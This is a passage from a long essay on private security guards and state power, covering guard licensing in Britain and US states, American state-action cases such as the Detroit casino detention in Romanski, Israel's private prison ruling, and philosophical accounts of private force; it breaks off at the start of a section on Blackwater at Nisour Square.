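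Licensing each guard would catch few of these failures. A licence can show that a young guard has no serious criminal record and has passed a course, but not whether his employer has given him a radio, who will cover his door while he reports a suspicious visitor, or which parts of a building the evening patrol skips. Companies decide those things, and the guard may be the person least able to change them.

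Saunders recommended that the government consider licensing the companies that supply guards. He also wanted it to review the rule that lets directly employed CCTV operators work without a licence. SMG's operators did not need one, though someone doing the same job for an outside contractor would have, a distinction that seems hard to justify from the public's point of view.

Licensing firms would let the regulator examine training, supervision and subcontracting before something went wrong, and threaten a firm's licence if it did not improve. It would also cost small firms money, and some badly run companies would write good policies and ignore them. In Denver, the one penalty the city imposed on Pinkerton did not stand, even though the city licensed firms. A business licensing system needs inspections and a clear rule about subcontractors.

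The Home Office had already consulted on licensing security businesses in 2012, but no such scheme was in place when the bomb went off. Parliament's largest change since the inquiry, the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, puts duties on the people who run venues instead of licensing security businesses. It is known as Martyn's Law after Martyn Hett, one of those killed. Venues that expect 200 or more people at a time must have procedures for an attack, such as evacuating or locking doors. Those that expect 800 or more must also take reasonable steps to make themselves less vulnerable.

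The Security Industry Authority will enforce these duties. The government promised venues at least two years to prepare, so the duties had not yet taken effect in late 2026. Martyn's Law would make the operator of an arena consider its blind spots, which addresses much of what went wrong in Manchester. It does not require companies that supply guards to hold a licence, and it leaves the exemption for directly employed camera operators unchanged.

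### The range of American rules

American states have never agreed on whether to license guards, or which ones. Joh (2004), in *The Paradox of Private Policing*, described state regulation as minimal and in some states non-existent. She quoted a 1998 survey of the statutes, which found that some states did little more than ask applicants "to promise that they are qualified to be a security guard". States that did regulate often covered only part of the industry, typically firms that sold guard services to others. These rules protected the firms' customers more than they protected the strangers whom guards stopped.

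The rules have tightened since then, but unevenly. In 2025 New York required eight hours of training before a guard started work, another 16 within 90 days, and an annual refresher. Florida required 40 hours for an unarmed guard's licence but exempted unarmed guards who worked only for their own employer, whom New York's law covered. Pennsylvania had a state training course for guards who carried lethal weapons on duty but none for unarmed guards. Idaho and Wyoming, like Colorado, had no state licence for guards.

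The number of training hours required is a crude measure of how well guards are trained. Eight good hours on when to let a thief leave could prevent more deaths than a 40-hour course spent mostly on fire exits and report writing. The exemptions probably matter more than the hours. A state can set a high training standard and still let a department store post an untrained guard at its door if the store employs him directly.

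Colorado has tried twice since Keltner's death to create a state licensing system. One bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB21-1120* (2021), would have created separate licences for armed guards, guards who might use physical force, and guards who only secured people or property. A House committee shelved it in May 2021, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *License Private Security Guards* (2021).

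The second bill, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Regulate Private Security Officers & Agencies* (2025), would have required fingerprint checks, training and a test for every guard from August 2026. To carry weapons, guards would have needed a commercial licence and a further endorsement. Employers would have had to register, carry at least $1 million of liability insurance and have some years of experience in the industry. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1262 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that about 16,500 guards would need a licence, at around $90 each plus $39.50 for the fingerprint check, and that there would be 170 complaints a year.

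The security industry did not oppose licensing itself. Large firms already vet and insure their staff, and they compete with firms that don't. Stephen Amitay, of the National Association of Security Companies, told legislators it was "unfathomable" that some Colorado guards had no licence, training or vetting. In *Written Testimony of Stephen Amitay* (2025), he welcomed the bill's coverage of directly employed guards and said that a growing number of states regulated them.

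But his association would not support the bill as drafted. The bill would have required employers to team every new guard with more experienced ones, which Amitay called impractical for posts with a single guard. He also objected that few members of the new licensing board would have experience running or regulating a security business, and that one seat was for a working guard with no management role. The first objection has some merit, since many sites could not afford extra guards. The second is weaker, because a board of mostly security managers might be slow to discipline their own firms, and a working guard knows things about instructions and staffing that managers may prefer not to discuss.

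One House committee approved the bill by eight votes to five in March 2025. On 7 April the Finance Committee voted 13 to 0 to postpone it indefinitely, which killed it. Some towns have considered their own rules, such as the Town of Vail's *Ordinance No. 5, Series 2023* (2023). Amitay told the legislators that parts of Colorado with no local rules had no way to remove a guard from security work, even if he acted dangerously.

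## Guards who are given police powers: the Detroit casino case

The US Constitution limits governments, not private people. A police officer who searches a bag without good reason violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures, but a shop guard who does the same does not. The exception is when a guard's conduct counts as the government's, which is called state action. In 2001 guards at a Detroit casino detained a 72-year-old woman over a five-cent token. A federal court held that the guard who led them was a state actor, because Michigan had given her a police officer's power of arrest.

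### What the ordinary rule allows

The ordinary rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921). J. C. McDowell ran the natural gas division of an oil and gas group until its managers dismissed him for alleged fraud. They took over his Pittsburgh office and put private detectives in charge. While the detectives were there, someone blew open two safes and broke open his desk. The managers later gave a letter from the desk to the Justice Department, which was preparing a fraud case against him.

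McDowell asked for his papers back, but the Court let the government keep them because officials had played no part in the seizure and had not known of it until months later. The Court assumed that McDowell could sue the people who took the papers. Justices Brandeis and Holmes dissented because they did not think a government lawyer should profit from papers he knew were stolen. A federal court in Washington still cited the majority's rule in 2025, according to Go Syfert's *Burdeau v. McDowell, 256 U.S. 465 (1921)*, a list of later citations.

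Suppose a shop guard unlawfully opens a customer's handbag to look for a stolen scarf and finds cocaine. If the police had nothing to do with the search, federal law lets prosecutors use the cocaine. The customer can sue the guard, but a jury may not award much to someone who had cocaine in her bag.

Questioning works in a similar way. Since *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), police have had to tell suspects in custody about their rights to silence and a lawyer before questioning them. In the California Supreme Court's *In re Deborah C* (1981), a plain-clothes store detective saw a 15-year-old girl pocket costume jewellery, took her to the security office and asked why she had done it, without giving any warning. She said a friend had told her it was easy to steal. The court allowed her answer as evidence, reasoning that store detectives lack the psychological advantage of official authority unless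 they present themselves as police. Courts can still exclude a confession that a guard obtains by physical or psychological abuse.

Chief Justice Bird agreed but stressed that the decision did not cover off-duty police officers working as guards. She thought an officer with a second job in a shop should still have to give the warning.

### The carousel at Glen Echo

In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court had already dealt with a guard who held public powers. Glen Echo, an amusement park near Washington, excluded Black visitors. On 30 June 1960, five young Black protesters got on its carousel with valid tickets. Francis Collins, a guard supplied by a detective agency, gave them five minutes to leave and then arrested them for trespassing. A Maryland court fined each of them $100.

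Collins wore the agency's uniform with a deputy sheriff's badge on it. Under the county code, the sheriff could appoint special deputies to protect a company's property if the company asked for them and paid their wages. Within their area, they had the same powers as other deputies. Such appointments are a common way to create special police.

Maryland's highest court upheld the convictions. It pointed out that Collins could have arrested the protesters as the park's employee, without using his powers as a deputy. The Supreme Court thought this irrelevant. Chief Justice Warren wrote that if a person is "possessed of state authority and purports to act under that authority", his action is state action. Collins had worn the badge and called himself a deputy sheriff in the paperwork. Maryland could not itself have enforced segregation at the park, so its deputy could not do so for the owner.

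Three justices dissented. They accepted that Collins had acted as a deputy, but saw no difference between his arrests and those of a regular officer sent from police headquarters. Justice Clark, who joined the majority, saw a difference because Collins had enforced the park's policy from the start, ordering the protesters to leave as well as arresting them. Clark said the case might have been different if an ordinary employee had ordered the protesters out and filed charges, and the police had become involved only afterwards.

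### A five-cent token

*Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment, et al* (2005) is a leading case on guards with arrest powers from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. On 7 August 2001 Stella Romanski went to the MotorCity Casino in Detroit with two friends to gamble and have lunch at the buffet. She noticed a five-cent token in the tray of a slot machine that had no chair in front of it. She picked up the token and took it back to the machine she had been playing.

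Four casino employees, including Marlene Brown, a security officer in plain clothes, surrounded Romanski. The casino did not allow customers to pick up abandoned tokens, which it called "slot-walking", but had not posted this policy anywhere. Brown said that Romanski became loud and belligerent, so she took Romanski to another room to explain the policy. Romanski said that Brown detained her on suspicion of theft.

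The room was small and had no windows, and a uniformed guard stood outside. By Romanski's account, Brown accused her of stealing the token, counted her money and took a nickel from it. Staff photographed her and copied her driving licence and social security card. Romanski said she went along with this because Brown claimed to be a police officer, had a badge and appeared to have handcuffs. Brown said she had called herself only a "security police officer".

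The casino banned Romanski for six months and cancelled her lunch ticket. While she waited for her bus, Brown followed her into the toilets and stood outside the cubicle.

Romanski sued for false arrest and false imprisonment under Michigan law. She also brought a claim under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting "under color of" state law. The trial judge told the jury that the guards had acted under color of state law. The jury found the arrest unlawful and awarded her $279.05 in compensation, made up of $9 for lunch, five cents for the token and $270 for distress. It also awarded punitive damages, solely on the constitutional claim, of $500 against Brown and $875,000 against the casino.

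The appeals court thought a large punitive award was right but $875,000 was too much. It was more than 3,000 times the compensation, and nobody had beaten Romanski, charged her or put her in jail. But a small sum would hardly deter a casino that took in nearly $1 million a day. The court told the trial judge to let Romanski choose between $600,000 and a new trial on damages. Without the constitutional claim, the casino would have owed $279.05.

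### Why the guard counted as the state

Courts use several tests for state action. Judge Clay relied on the public function test, under which a private person counts as a state actor when using a power that traditionally belongs only to the state. The Michigan state police had licensed Brown as a private security police officer. Michigan law gave such officers the same authority as the police to arrest people without a warrant, but only on their employer's premises, during working hours and in full uniform.

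Clay compared two earlier cases from Illinois. In *Payton*, Chicago had given the defendants, who were special police officers, the powers of its regular police at the places they guarded, and the court held that they could be state actors. In *Wade*, the guard worked for a public housing authority. He could carry a handgun, use deadly force in self-defence and hold trespassers in the lobby until the police came. The court treated him as private because ordinary citizens can have all those powers. Other courts had reached the same conclusion as in *Payton* about railway police, university police and a special patrolman in a New York department store.

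Brown's power was much closer to that of the Chicago officers. She could arrest people anywhere in the casino for the same offences as a police officer could. The shopkeeper's privilege, by contrast, is a private right, and using it does not make a shop's guard a state actor.

The casino argued that its policy barred guards from using their statutory power to arrest. Clay answered that the statute granting the power contained no such restriction, and that the jury had found that Brown did arrest Romanski.

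Brown was in plain clothes, although the statute requires full uniform. The casino conceded that the statute applied and never argued that being out of uniform deprived her of the power. That argument might not have helped it much, because the Supreme Court had said in *Griffin* that an act can be state action even if state law did not authorise it.

Judge Farris dissented. He thought the guards' behaviour was outrageous but served only the casino's interests. In his view, a guard becomes a state actor by exercising a power that belongs exclusively to the state, not merely by having one. He pointed to *Grand Rapids v. Impens* (1982), in which Michigan's highest court held that store guards did not have to give *Miranda* warnings and that licensing alone did not bring them under the Constitution. A note published with the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 338.1079* (1968), the section on licensing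 these guards, cites the same ruling. Clay replied that the guards in *Impens* had not arrested anyone and had only asked questions, which anybody may do.

Farris had a point in distinguishing between having a power and using it. The jury found that Brown arrested Romanski, but that does not show which authority she was using, since private people can make arrests too. Clay's opinion concentrates on the first part of the *Griffin* test, the possession of state authority. The second part, claiming to act under that authority, would have been easy to meet on Romanski's account, in which Brown said she was a police officer. Even on Brown's account, she used much the same title as on her state licence. The court could have reached the same result more cautiously by letting a jury decide whether she had acted as an officer or as an ordinary employee.

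The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2006. In 1978 it had expressly left open whether a state could avoid constitutional limits by delegating police work to private people.

### The same casino without the licences

Seven other customers of the MotorCity Casino lost in the Sixth Circuit's *Lindsey v. Detroit Entertainment* (2007), which shows how much depended on Brown's licence. Six had taken tokens or credits they believed were abandoned, and the seventh was with a woman who had found a token. Between April 2000 and March 2001, guards locked them in a detention room, some allegedly for several hours, and then banned them.

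According to the plaintiffs' own complaint, none of the guards had the power to arrest people for minor offences when they detained six of the seven plaintiffs. Some guards received that power in late 2000. For the seventh plaintiff, William Slaten, the record didn't show whether the guards had licences. The judges found this "somewhat troubling" because the casino had the information, but Slaten had to prove state action and had no evidence of it.

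The ruling dealt only with the constitutional claim, and locking an innocent customer in a room can be false imprisonment whether or not the guard has a licence. Still, these customers had been through much the same thing as Romanski, some for longer. The difference was whether the guards had a licence, which customers could not see, and Romanski herself had not known that Brown had one.

In *Douglas Moore v Detroit Entertainment LLC* (2008), the Michigan Court of Appeals had to decide whether to follow *Romanski*. A security manager at the same casino had turned a man away because he seemed drunk. The man protested, and nearby guards announced that an assault had occurred. Guards and Detroit police officers caught up with him outside, where a guard told him he could come back to the casino or go with the police. When the man's lawyer asked the officers whether they agreed, they reportedly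 said "we don't care, it's your call". The man went back, and guards kept him in a locked room for more than two hours. A jury later acquitted him of the assault.

The court gave two reasons for holding that the guards were state actors. They had state licences, and they had acted jointly with the police. The officers' reported answer sounds more like indifference than approval, but they were present and had helped leave the man with only two choices. Joint action matters because it can apply to any guard, including one with no special powers.

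The dissenting judge warned that the decision could affect other people with state licences. The majority replied that it would not affect plumbers and barbers, whose licences do not give them a power that otherwise belongs only to the state.

### Public duties with public powers

After these cases, a court in Michigan would ask what the law allowed the guard to do that an ordinary citizen could not. If the law gave him a broad power of arrest, and he was on duty where it applied, he is probably a state actor. He then needs probable cause to arrest someone, and he may not discriminate by race on a client's behalf. If he had only a citizen's power of arrest and the shopkeeper's privilege, he is probably a private actor unless he was working with the police.

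Michigan police must respect the Fourth Amendment when they arrest people. If the state could avoid that limit by having a casino's employee make the arrest, the limit would protect people only when the state chose to use its own staff. (Israel's Supreme Court has considered the separate question of whether a state may hand over coercive powers at all, in a case about a private prison.) The casino also benefits from having guards with police powers, so it can reasonably be asked to accept the liability that comes with those powers.

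Georgia would be a harder case, which a judge could reasonably decide either way. Since 2021 its licensed guards have been able to detain people in situations where a passer-by may not. In *Lindsey*, the court described the important fact in *Romanski* as an arrest power that "was not possessed by the citizens of Michigan at large", and a person detained in Georgia could make the same argument. But a Georgia guard can only detain people, other businesses have a similar power over suspected thieves, and the Sixth Circuit's decisions do not bind Georgia courts.

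### California's wider view

In *People v. Zelinski* (1979), the California Supreme Court started from what a guard was doing rather than the powers he held. Store detectives at a Zody's department store saw Virginia Zelinski put a blouse in her purse and leave without paying. They arrested her, took her to the security office and searched her and the purse. They found a pill bottle containing heroin and gave it to the police.

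California law let people making a citizen's arrest take weapons from the suspect, but not search for other things. The search was therefore illegal, but under *Burdeau* the heroin would still have been admissible. The California judges excluded it under the state's constitution. They reasoned that a store that only wanted its blouse back could have demanded it and let Zelinski go. By holding her for prosecution, the detectives were using the state's coercive power to serve a public interest.

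Because this approach does not depend on a licence, it avoids treating identical detentions differently. It also reflects the fact that guards, unlike most people, make arrests as part of their job and can learn from a court ruling. Oddly, though, the rule covers a store that illegally searches a shoplifter and then calls the police, but not one that releases her after the same search, so a store that keeps everything private faces less scrutiny.

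*Zelinski* lost most of its force within a few years. In June 1982 voters approved Proposition 8, which generally stopped California courts from excluding relevant evidence in criminal cases. In *In re Lance W.* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that judges could now exclude illegally obtained evidence only where the federal Constitution required it, although the kind of search at issue in *Zelinski* remained unlawful.

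The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Christopher H* (1991) applied this to two boys whom guards had questioned at a shopping mall. One guard noticed a bulge under a boy's sweatshirt, asked him to lift it and found a loaded .357 Magnum. The other boy then produced his own gun. The trial judge excluded the weapons because of *Zelinski*, but the appeals court reversed. A federal appeals court had already refused to rely on *Zelinski* to treat citizen's arrests as state action in section 1983 cases.

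### Police work below the line

Guards can do a great deal of police work without the powers that made Brown a state actor. Sklansky (1999), in *The Private Police*, and Joh both raised this objection to the way American law separates private guards from the police. A guard can patrol, watch and question people, make a bag search a condition of entry, hold suspected thieves, and pass what he finds to prosecutors.

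In *Christopher H*, the California Court of Appeal described a case from the Santa Cruz Beach Boardwalk. Guards found a man with what looked like marijuana, searched him with his consent and found LSD as well. They handcuffed him, took him to a security office that the police also used, and called the police. The guards also had access to police radios. The court still held that they had acted privately, partly because their uniforms were marked "security" and the police had not encouraged the arrest.

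This distinction also gives businesses a reason to refuse police powers for their guards. Under *Romanski* and *Lindsey*, a casino can reduce its legal risk by employing guards without the special licence to do much the same work. This has some benefit, since fewer private employees will have a police officer's power of arrest, but it does little to protect a customer held in a locked room.

*Constitutional Limits on Private Policing and the State's Allocation of Force* (Enion, 2009) proposed extending constitutional limits to more guards. The idea of the state monopoly on force supports this well. If the state decides who may use force, it bears some responsibility for what a guard does with its permission. But the state permits everyone to use some force, so if permission were enough, a passer-by who grabbed a mugger would be a state actor too. A workable rule would need a narrower category,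 such as people who detain others for a living.

Rushin (2012), whose *The Regulation of Private Police* included a survey of state licensing laws, replied that statutes would deter misconduct better than constitutional limits. He is probably right about searches and questioning, because the main constitutional remedy there is to exclude evidence from a trial, and many encounters with guards never lead to one. The California Supreme Court cited a 1976 study in which more than half of the store representatives contacted said their policy was to release most shoplifters without involving the police. The risk of losing evidence does not deter a store that does not plan to prosecute. A statute can require training, give people a way to complain and let a regulator suspend a guard, whether or not anyone goes to court.

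Statutes depend on legislators passing them, and Colorado's failed twice. Lawsuits under section 1983 also deter in a way that excluding evidence does not, as the award against the casino shows. A state can use both statutes and constitutional liability. Michigan could keep constitutional liability for guards with arrest powers and also require them to wear a badge showing those powers. Customers would then know which guards could arrest them, and someone in Slaten's position would not lose because a record was missing from the casino's own files.

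## Why some coercion may be reserved to the state: Israel's private prison judgment

The American cases about the MotorCity guards dealt with the limits that came with a police officer's power of arrest. Nobody asked the judges whether Michigan should have given that power to a casino's employees. Israel's Supreme Court faced a similar question about a prison in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), and eight of nine judges struck down a law that provided for a privately run prison. Most of them thought that being held by a profit-making company was in itself a wrong to the prisoner. The judges had found no other court that had ruled prison privatisation unconstitutional.

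### The prison near Beersheba

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, changed the law on prisons in 2004 to let a company build and run one prison near Beersheba for up to 800 people. The contract was to last almost 25 years. State prisons were badly overcrowded, and the government expected the private prison to cost it 20 to 25% less than a similar state prison. A law college's human rights division and a retired senior prison officer challenged the law, and a serving prisoner later joined them. In March 2009, three months before construction was due to finish, the Court ordered the state not to open the prison.

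The company's governor could isolate a prisoner for up to 48 hours, order a visual search of his naked body, demand a urine sample and approve the use of reasonable force to search him. Its guards could arrest people without a warrant, as the police can, and could use firearms in some situations, such as to stop an escape. Other trained employees could restrain a violent prisoner until a guard came.

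The Knesset let only the state try prisoners for breaking prison rules or extend their isolation beyond 48 hours. The company's fee could not depend on how many prisoners it held, and state inspectors would monitor the prison. Legislators seem to have wanted the company to guard prisoners without punishing them, but the law didn't fully separate guarding from punishment. The governor could withdraw a prisoner's privileges, and the parole board had to consider his recommendation when it decided on early release.

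### Why the majority objected

The Court's president, Dorit Beinisch, concluded that a private prison would infringe a prisoner's rights more than a state prison, even assuming he served the same sentence in the same conditions. She thought it was reasonable to fear that private prisons would treat people worse, but she did not find that they do, because the foreign evidence was mixed and other countries supervised their prisons differently.

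Her argument about liberty starts from the principle that a state may lock someone up only to serve an essential public interest, so it matters whether the people holding him are acting mainly for the public or for themselves. A company acts mainly for profit, which has nothing to do with the reasons for his sentence. She did not think the judge's sentence settled the matter, because the prison's staff restrict his liberty every day he is there.

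The dignity argument is that the company would use its prisoners as a means of making money. Beinisch added that an institution can be disrespectful because of what it means to a society, even if nobody inside it intends disrespect. In her view, Israelis saw imprisonment as a task for the state, so putting a company in charge showed prisoners less respect.

Israeli law allows parliament to infringe rights if, among other conditions, the infringement is proportionate. Beinisch accepted for the sake of argument that the prison would save money and improve conditions, and she could not identify a less harmful way of doing both. But the law failed the last step of the proportionality test because she found that the harm to liberty and dignity outweighed those benefits, and she thought the state should pay for better prisons if it wanted them.

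The emphasis on profit is open to question, because state prison officers also work for money. Justice Edmond Levy, who dissented, compared the company's profit with the promotions and pensions that motivate officials. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a company paid a fixed fee earns more by spending less on food, unless inspectors catch it or the contract penalises it, while a prison officer's pay does not usually depend on such savings.

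Beinisch's judgment does not forbid private guards. Her ruling was narrower than her broad language about organised force might suggest. She expressly left open whether the state could transfer other law enforcement functions to private firms, and she had no objection to companies running a prison's kitchens or laundry.

### Levy's dissent

Levy agreed that being locked up for someone else's profit adds to a prisoner's humiliation, but he rejected the idea that no improvement in conditions could make up for it. He quoted a 2008 inspection of 15 state facilities, which found cockroaches, suffocating cells and prisoners who had to shower where their cellmates had just relieved themselves. In one isolation wing, inmates received a bottle of water, plus another bottle and a bag to use as a toilet. Levy thought a private prison that could end such treatment might protect dignity better than the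 state did.

He argued that the state had exchanged direct power for a power to supervise, and that the Court should find out whether the supervision worked. Prisoners could sue the company, inspectors could investigate it, and the state could take the prison back. He concluded that "time will tell". He also pointed out that Israelis had for years accepted private security at public sites.

The majority replied that a pilot project still infringes the rights of the people in it. This is convincing only if the infringement is serious enough to outweigh the benefit, and the judges disagreed about whether it was. A prisoner sleeping on a mattress on the floor might reasonably prefer the private prison. But he would not get to choose, and the state could improve his conditions without hiring a private operator.

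### Stopping an attacker and punishing him

Suppose a man runs at a bodyguard's client with a knife. The bodyguard knocks him down, kicks the knife away and pins him to wait for the police. The client says the man deserves something to remember, and the bodyguard breaks his finger. In England or the United States, the bodyguard may use reasonable force to stop the attack, but breaking the finger is a crime even if a court later sends the man to prison for ten years.

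Lawyers would say, correctly, that breaking the finger of the man on the ground was unnecessary for protection because he was no longer a threat. But it may have been necessary for the client's purpose, which was to make the attacker suffer. The law does not let a guard use force for that purpose. The absence of a threat does not explain this rule, and philosophers and lawyers have given quite different reasons for it.

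Statutes can make it hard to tell protection from punishment. Charles and Miller (2024) argue that expansions of the American law on self-defence, defence of property and citizen's arrest have created a "New Outlawry". Outlawry was an old practice in which a ruler withdrew protection from a person and left others free to use violence against him. Texas's rule on shooting thieves at night gives their argument some support. A person shot over a stolen necklace suffers far more than any court would impose for the theft, even though the shooter is formally protecting property and not punishing anyone.

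### Nozick's protective agencies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people living without a state. Following John Locke, he assumed that each of them has a natural right to defend himself and to punish anyone who wrongs him. People find this dangerous and tiring to do alone, so they hire protective agencies to defend them, judge disputes and punish offenders.

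When clients of two agencies have a dispute, the agencies may fight until one wins or agree to accept the same arbitrator. Nozick thought that either way, one agency or one federation of agencies would come to dominate each area. Nobody has to plan this, because clients prefer an agency that can enforce its decisions.

Some people will still refuse to join the dominant agency and will punish wrongs themselves. If one of them thinks a client of the agency has robbed him, he may be mistaken, or he may punish the thief too harshly. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick allowed the agency to prohibit such private enforcement because it exposes others to open conflict or the fear of it. The agency then has a monopoly much like a state's, although its monopoly does not cover immediate self-defence.

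The agency must also compensate the people it has stopped, because they can no longer enforce their rights against its clients. Nozick thought it would most likely do this by protecting them in disputes with those clients, charging less than the full price if they could not otherwise afford it. An agency that began by serving only paying clients would therefore end up protecting people who had never hired it.

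For Nozick, stopping a knife attack and punishing the attacker both begin as individual rights that a client can pay someone else to exercise. A guard may still stop the attack, because the client could die before anyone more reliable can act, but he may not punish the attacker, because private punishment is too likely to go wrong. On this view, punishment is not inherently unsuitable for a private firm. If a court had fairly tried the prisoners and inspectors watched the guards, it is hard to see how Nozick could have objected to the prison near Beersheba.

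The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard attacked each step in Nozick's argument from protection agency to state in a chapter republished by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. He argued that if fear justifies banning independents, people might equally fear the dominant agency, which is better armed than anyone else and judges its own reliability. He also doubted that the agency could compensate a committed anarchist by offering him the services of the institution he opposes.

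A defender of Nozick can answer the second point by saying that compensation is meant to restore a person's security and need not change his opinion of the state. The first point is harder to answer. Every agency has a right to stop unreliable punishment, and Nozick's prevails because it is strongest, which does not make its judgments correct. Still, an independent who wants to punish someone on his own evidence cannot complain much when others want to test that evidence first.

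### Thorburn's temporary officials

Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, starts from public authority instead of individual rights. He points out that even when there are excellent reasons for using force, it can be unlawful because the wrong person decided to use it. If a prison officer punishes an offender before the court has passed sentence, Thorburn says the law would treat her as a vigilante, even if the court later imposes the same punishment. A police officer who searches a house without the required warrant has a similar problem, even if a magistrate would certainly have granted one.

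Every justified use of force therefore needs a decision by someone with the legal power to make it, usually an official. If a private citizen has to make an arrest or repel an attack, Thorburn regards him as a public official "pro tempore" (for the time being). He has this authority only because the situation makes it necessary, and his judgment is subject to limits similar to those on an official's.

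On this account, the bodyguard may decide whether to use force in the knife attack because someone has to decide before an official can arrive. Punishment can wait for a court's decision, and until the court sentences the attacker, even the most senior prison officer may not punish him.

Much of the law on private arrests fits this account. In England a guard may make an arrest only if it seems impracticable for a constable to do it, and he must then hand the suspect over. *R v Self* fits less well, because Thorburn thinks a court should ask whether the person making the arrest used his discretion reasonably, instead of deciding the matter afresh, and Frost had good reason to suspect Self. Thorburn could reply that a person must first be acting within his jurisdiction, and that English law gives a citizen no jurisdiction to arrest for a past theft unless the theft was actually committed.

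This kind of authority fits the prison near Beersheba poorly, because its employees would not have been filling in for a missing official in an emergency. The government signed a contract for almost 25 years, so it had time to recruit prison officers.

A bodyguard seems an unlikely public official because he is openly partial. If attackers threaten his client and a stranger, he will save the client, and his contract probably requires it. We would think badly of a police officer who ignored the stranger for not having paid. Thorburn can answer that public authority governs how the bodyguard treats the attacker, regardless of whom he chooses to save. The bodyguard may consider how dangerous the attacker is and whether a shove would be enough, but not how much the client dislikes the attacker.

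That reply is persuasive for arrests, because the arrester is holding someone for the courts. It is less persuasive for self-defence, which Thorburn himself calls a murkier context. A woman fighting off a rapist is protecting herself, and it seems odd to say she needs to borrow the state's authority to do so.

Thorburn (2020), in *Policing and public office*, later considered how police powers can be consistent with equality before the law. He admitted that they come dangerously close to the privileges of rank under Europe's old monarchies. He defends them by pointing to the special position of policing in the legal order. Georgia's licensed guards are harder to defend in this way, because they use their extra detention power on behalf of a client.

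### Dorfman and Harel on acts of the state

In *The Case Against Privatization*, the Israeli legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel go further than Beinisch and argue that private people cannot carry out some government decisions at all. They say that a private jailer who does exactly what a court has ordered has acted in conformity with the order but has not executed it, because his act is not an act of the state.

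In *Inherently Public Goods*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) use "inherently public goods" to mean goods that private bodies cannot provide even in principle. They think punishment is justified partly as a way of condemning a crime. A prisoner in a private prison serves the same sentence, but in their view the state has not condemned him by holding him there.

Stopping a knife attack is different because the client is safe whoever knocks the attacker down, so the bodyguard does not have to speak for anyone. When he breaks the man's finger, he can cause pain and express the client's anger, but he cannot express the public's condemnation. Hiring him also does not privatise anything in the usual sense. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes privatisation as private provision of something the state typically supplies through its officials, and people have always been able to defend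 one another.

Beinisch's objection for the Israeli majority depended heavily on profit, so it might not apply to a prison run by a charity. Dorfman and Harel would still object, because a charity's employees are not public officials either.

But it is difficult to say what makes a person's act an act of the state. The Israeli law applied the criminal provisions on civil servants to the company's employees, and Beinisch thought the courts could review the company much as they would a public body. If the guards followed the same rules and answered to the same courts as state guards, their private employment seems a weak reason to say that nobody had carried out the sentence. Volokh (2024) called the work of Dorfman and Harel among the most sophisticated of its kind, but complained that many supposedly fundamental objections to privatisation turn out not to be fundamental, or to be about something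 else.

Dorfman and Harel can reply that an official defers to the state's judgment as part of the job, whereas a company defers only as far as its contract requires. This difference matters because rules cannot cover everything that happens on a prison wing, and Beinisch noted that supervisors can review many quick decisions only afterwards. But it is a difference of degree, since a conscientious contract guard may follow the state's wishes more faithfully than a state officer who takes bribes.

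### Judging private force by its results

On a functional view, how well private agents do the job and whether people can hold them to account matter more than whose act it is. Levy came close to this view, but his concession about dignity shows he did not think only results mattered.

On this view, a guard may stop an attack because he is there and can see most of what he needs to know. But he is badly placed to punish anyone, because he has heard only one side, his client is angry, and nobody can undo a wrongful beating. A court works slowly, but it can hear witnesses and correct some of its mistakes on appeal.

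This approach has the advantage of making people look for evidence. In *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, Medina criticised the Court for treating the culture of profit-making firms as a danger based on untested assumptions about outcomes. The criticism is stronger against Justice Procaccia, who relied on the risk of future abuse, than against Beinisch, who said a mere risk was not enough.

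Suppose, though, that a security firm set up its own tribunal and convicted fewer innocent people than the criminal courts. A purely functional view seems to allow the firm to sentence shoplifters to a month in its own cells. Most people would find this alarming even if the tribunal really did make fewer wrongful convictions.

A defender of the functional view could reply that doing the job well takes more than low error rates. Accountability to the firm's clients, who can replace it if they dislike its work, is not enough because the people it locks up have no such power and had no vote on its rules. This reply rules out the firm's tribunal, but it also brings the functional view closer to its rivals, because the tribunal's defect is a lack of public control.

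### Protection for those who pay

Under all of these explanations, a rich person may still hire more protection than a poor one. In *The Private Police*, Sklansky was concerned that if people who can afford guards feel safe, they may become less willing to support a police force that protects everyone.

Suppose households on a private estate pay for a night patrol, and their town then proposes a higher tax to hire more police. The residents may feel they are being asked to pay twice. If they vote the tax down, the police will have less money for streets where nobody can afford a patrol. Those streets will be less safe, even though the guards have done nothing unlawful and the residents are no worse than other voters.

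Dorfman and Harel (2015) argue in *Against Privatization as Such* that privatisation also cuts citizens off from public decision-making and weakens their sense of shared responsibility. A resident unhappy with the estate's patrol complains to the company, whereas if she were unhappy with the police, she might go to a public meeting and ask for a change that also helped people elsewhere in town.

The predicted decline in support may not happen. The residents still need the police when they leave the estate, and their guards need someone to hand suspects to. Private patrols may also leave officers more time for other areas. British retailers employ many guards and still press the government for more action against shop crime. But they mainly want to protect their own staff and stock, and may care little about burglaries on a housing estate.

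Nozick's principle of compensation offers one way to limit the inequality. It gives the poorer streets no claim against the estate, because hiring a patrol does not stop anyone else from defending themselves. But Georgia did restrict its residents when it abolished the general power of citizen's arrest. If a state owes compensation to people it stops from enforcing their own rights, Georgia owes something to residents who cannot afford a guard, most obviously a police force that comes when they call.

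## Bodyguards in a war zone: Blackwater at Nisour Square

When guards shot people in Fort Worth and Denver, local police investigated, and local prosecutors applied the same law that bound everyone else in the city. American bodyguards in Iraq worked largely outside the reach of local police, prosecutors and law. On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a private military contractor that protected US diplomats, opened fire at Nisour Square, a traffic circle in Baghdad. They killed 14 Iraqi civilians and wounded at least 17. American prosecutors took seven years to convict four of the guards, and the President pardoned all four in December 2020.

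### What happened in the square

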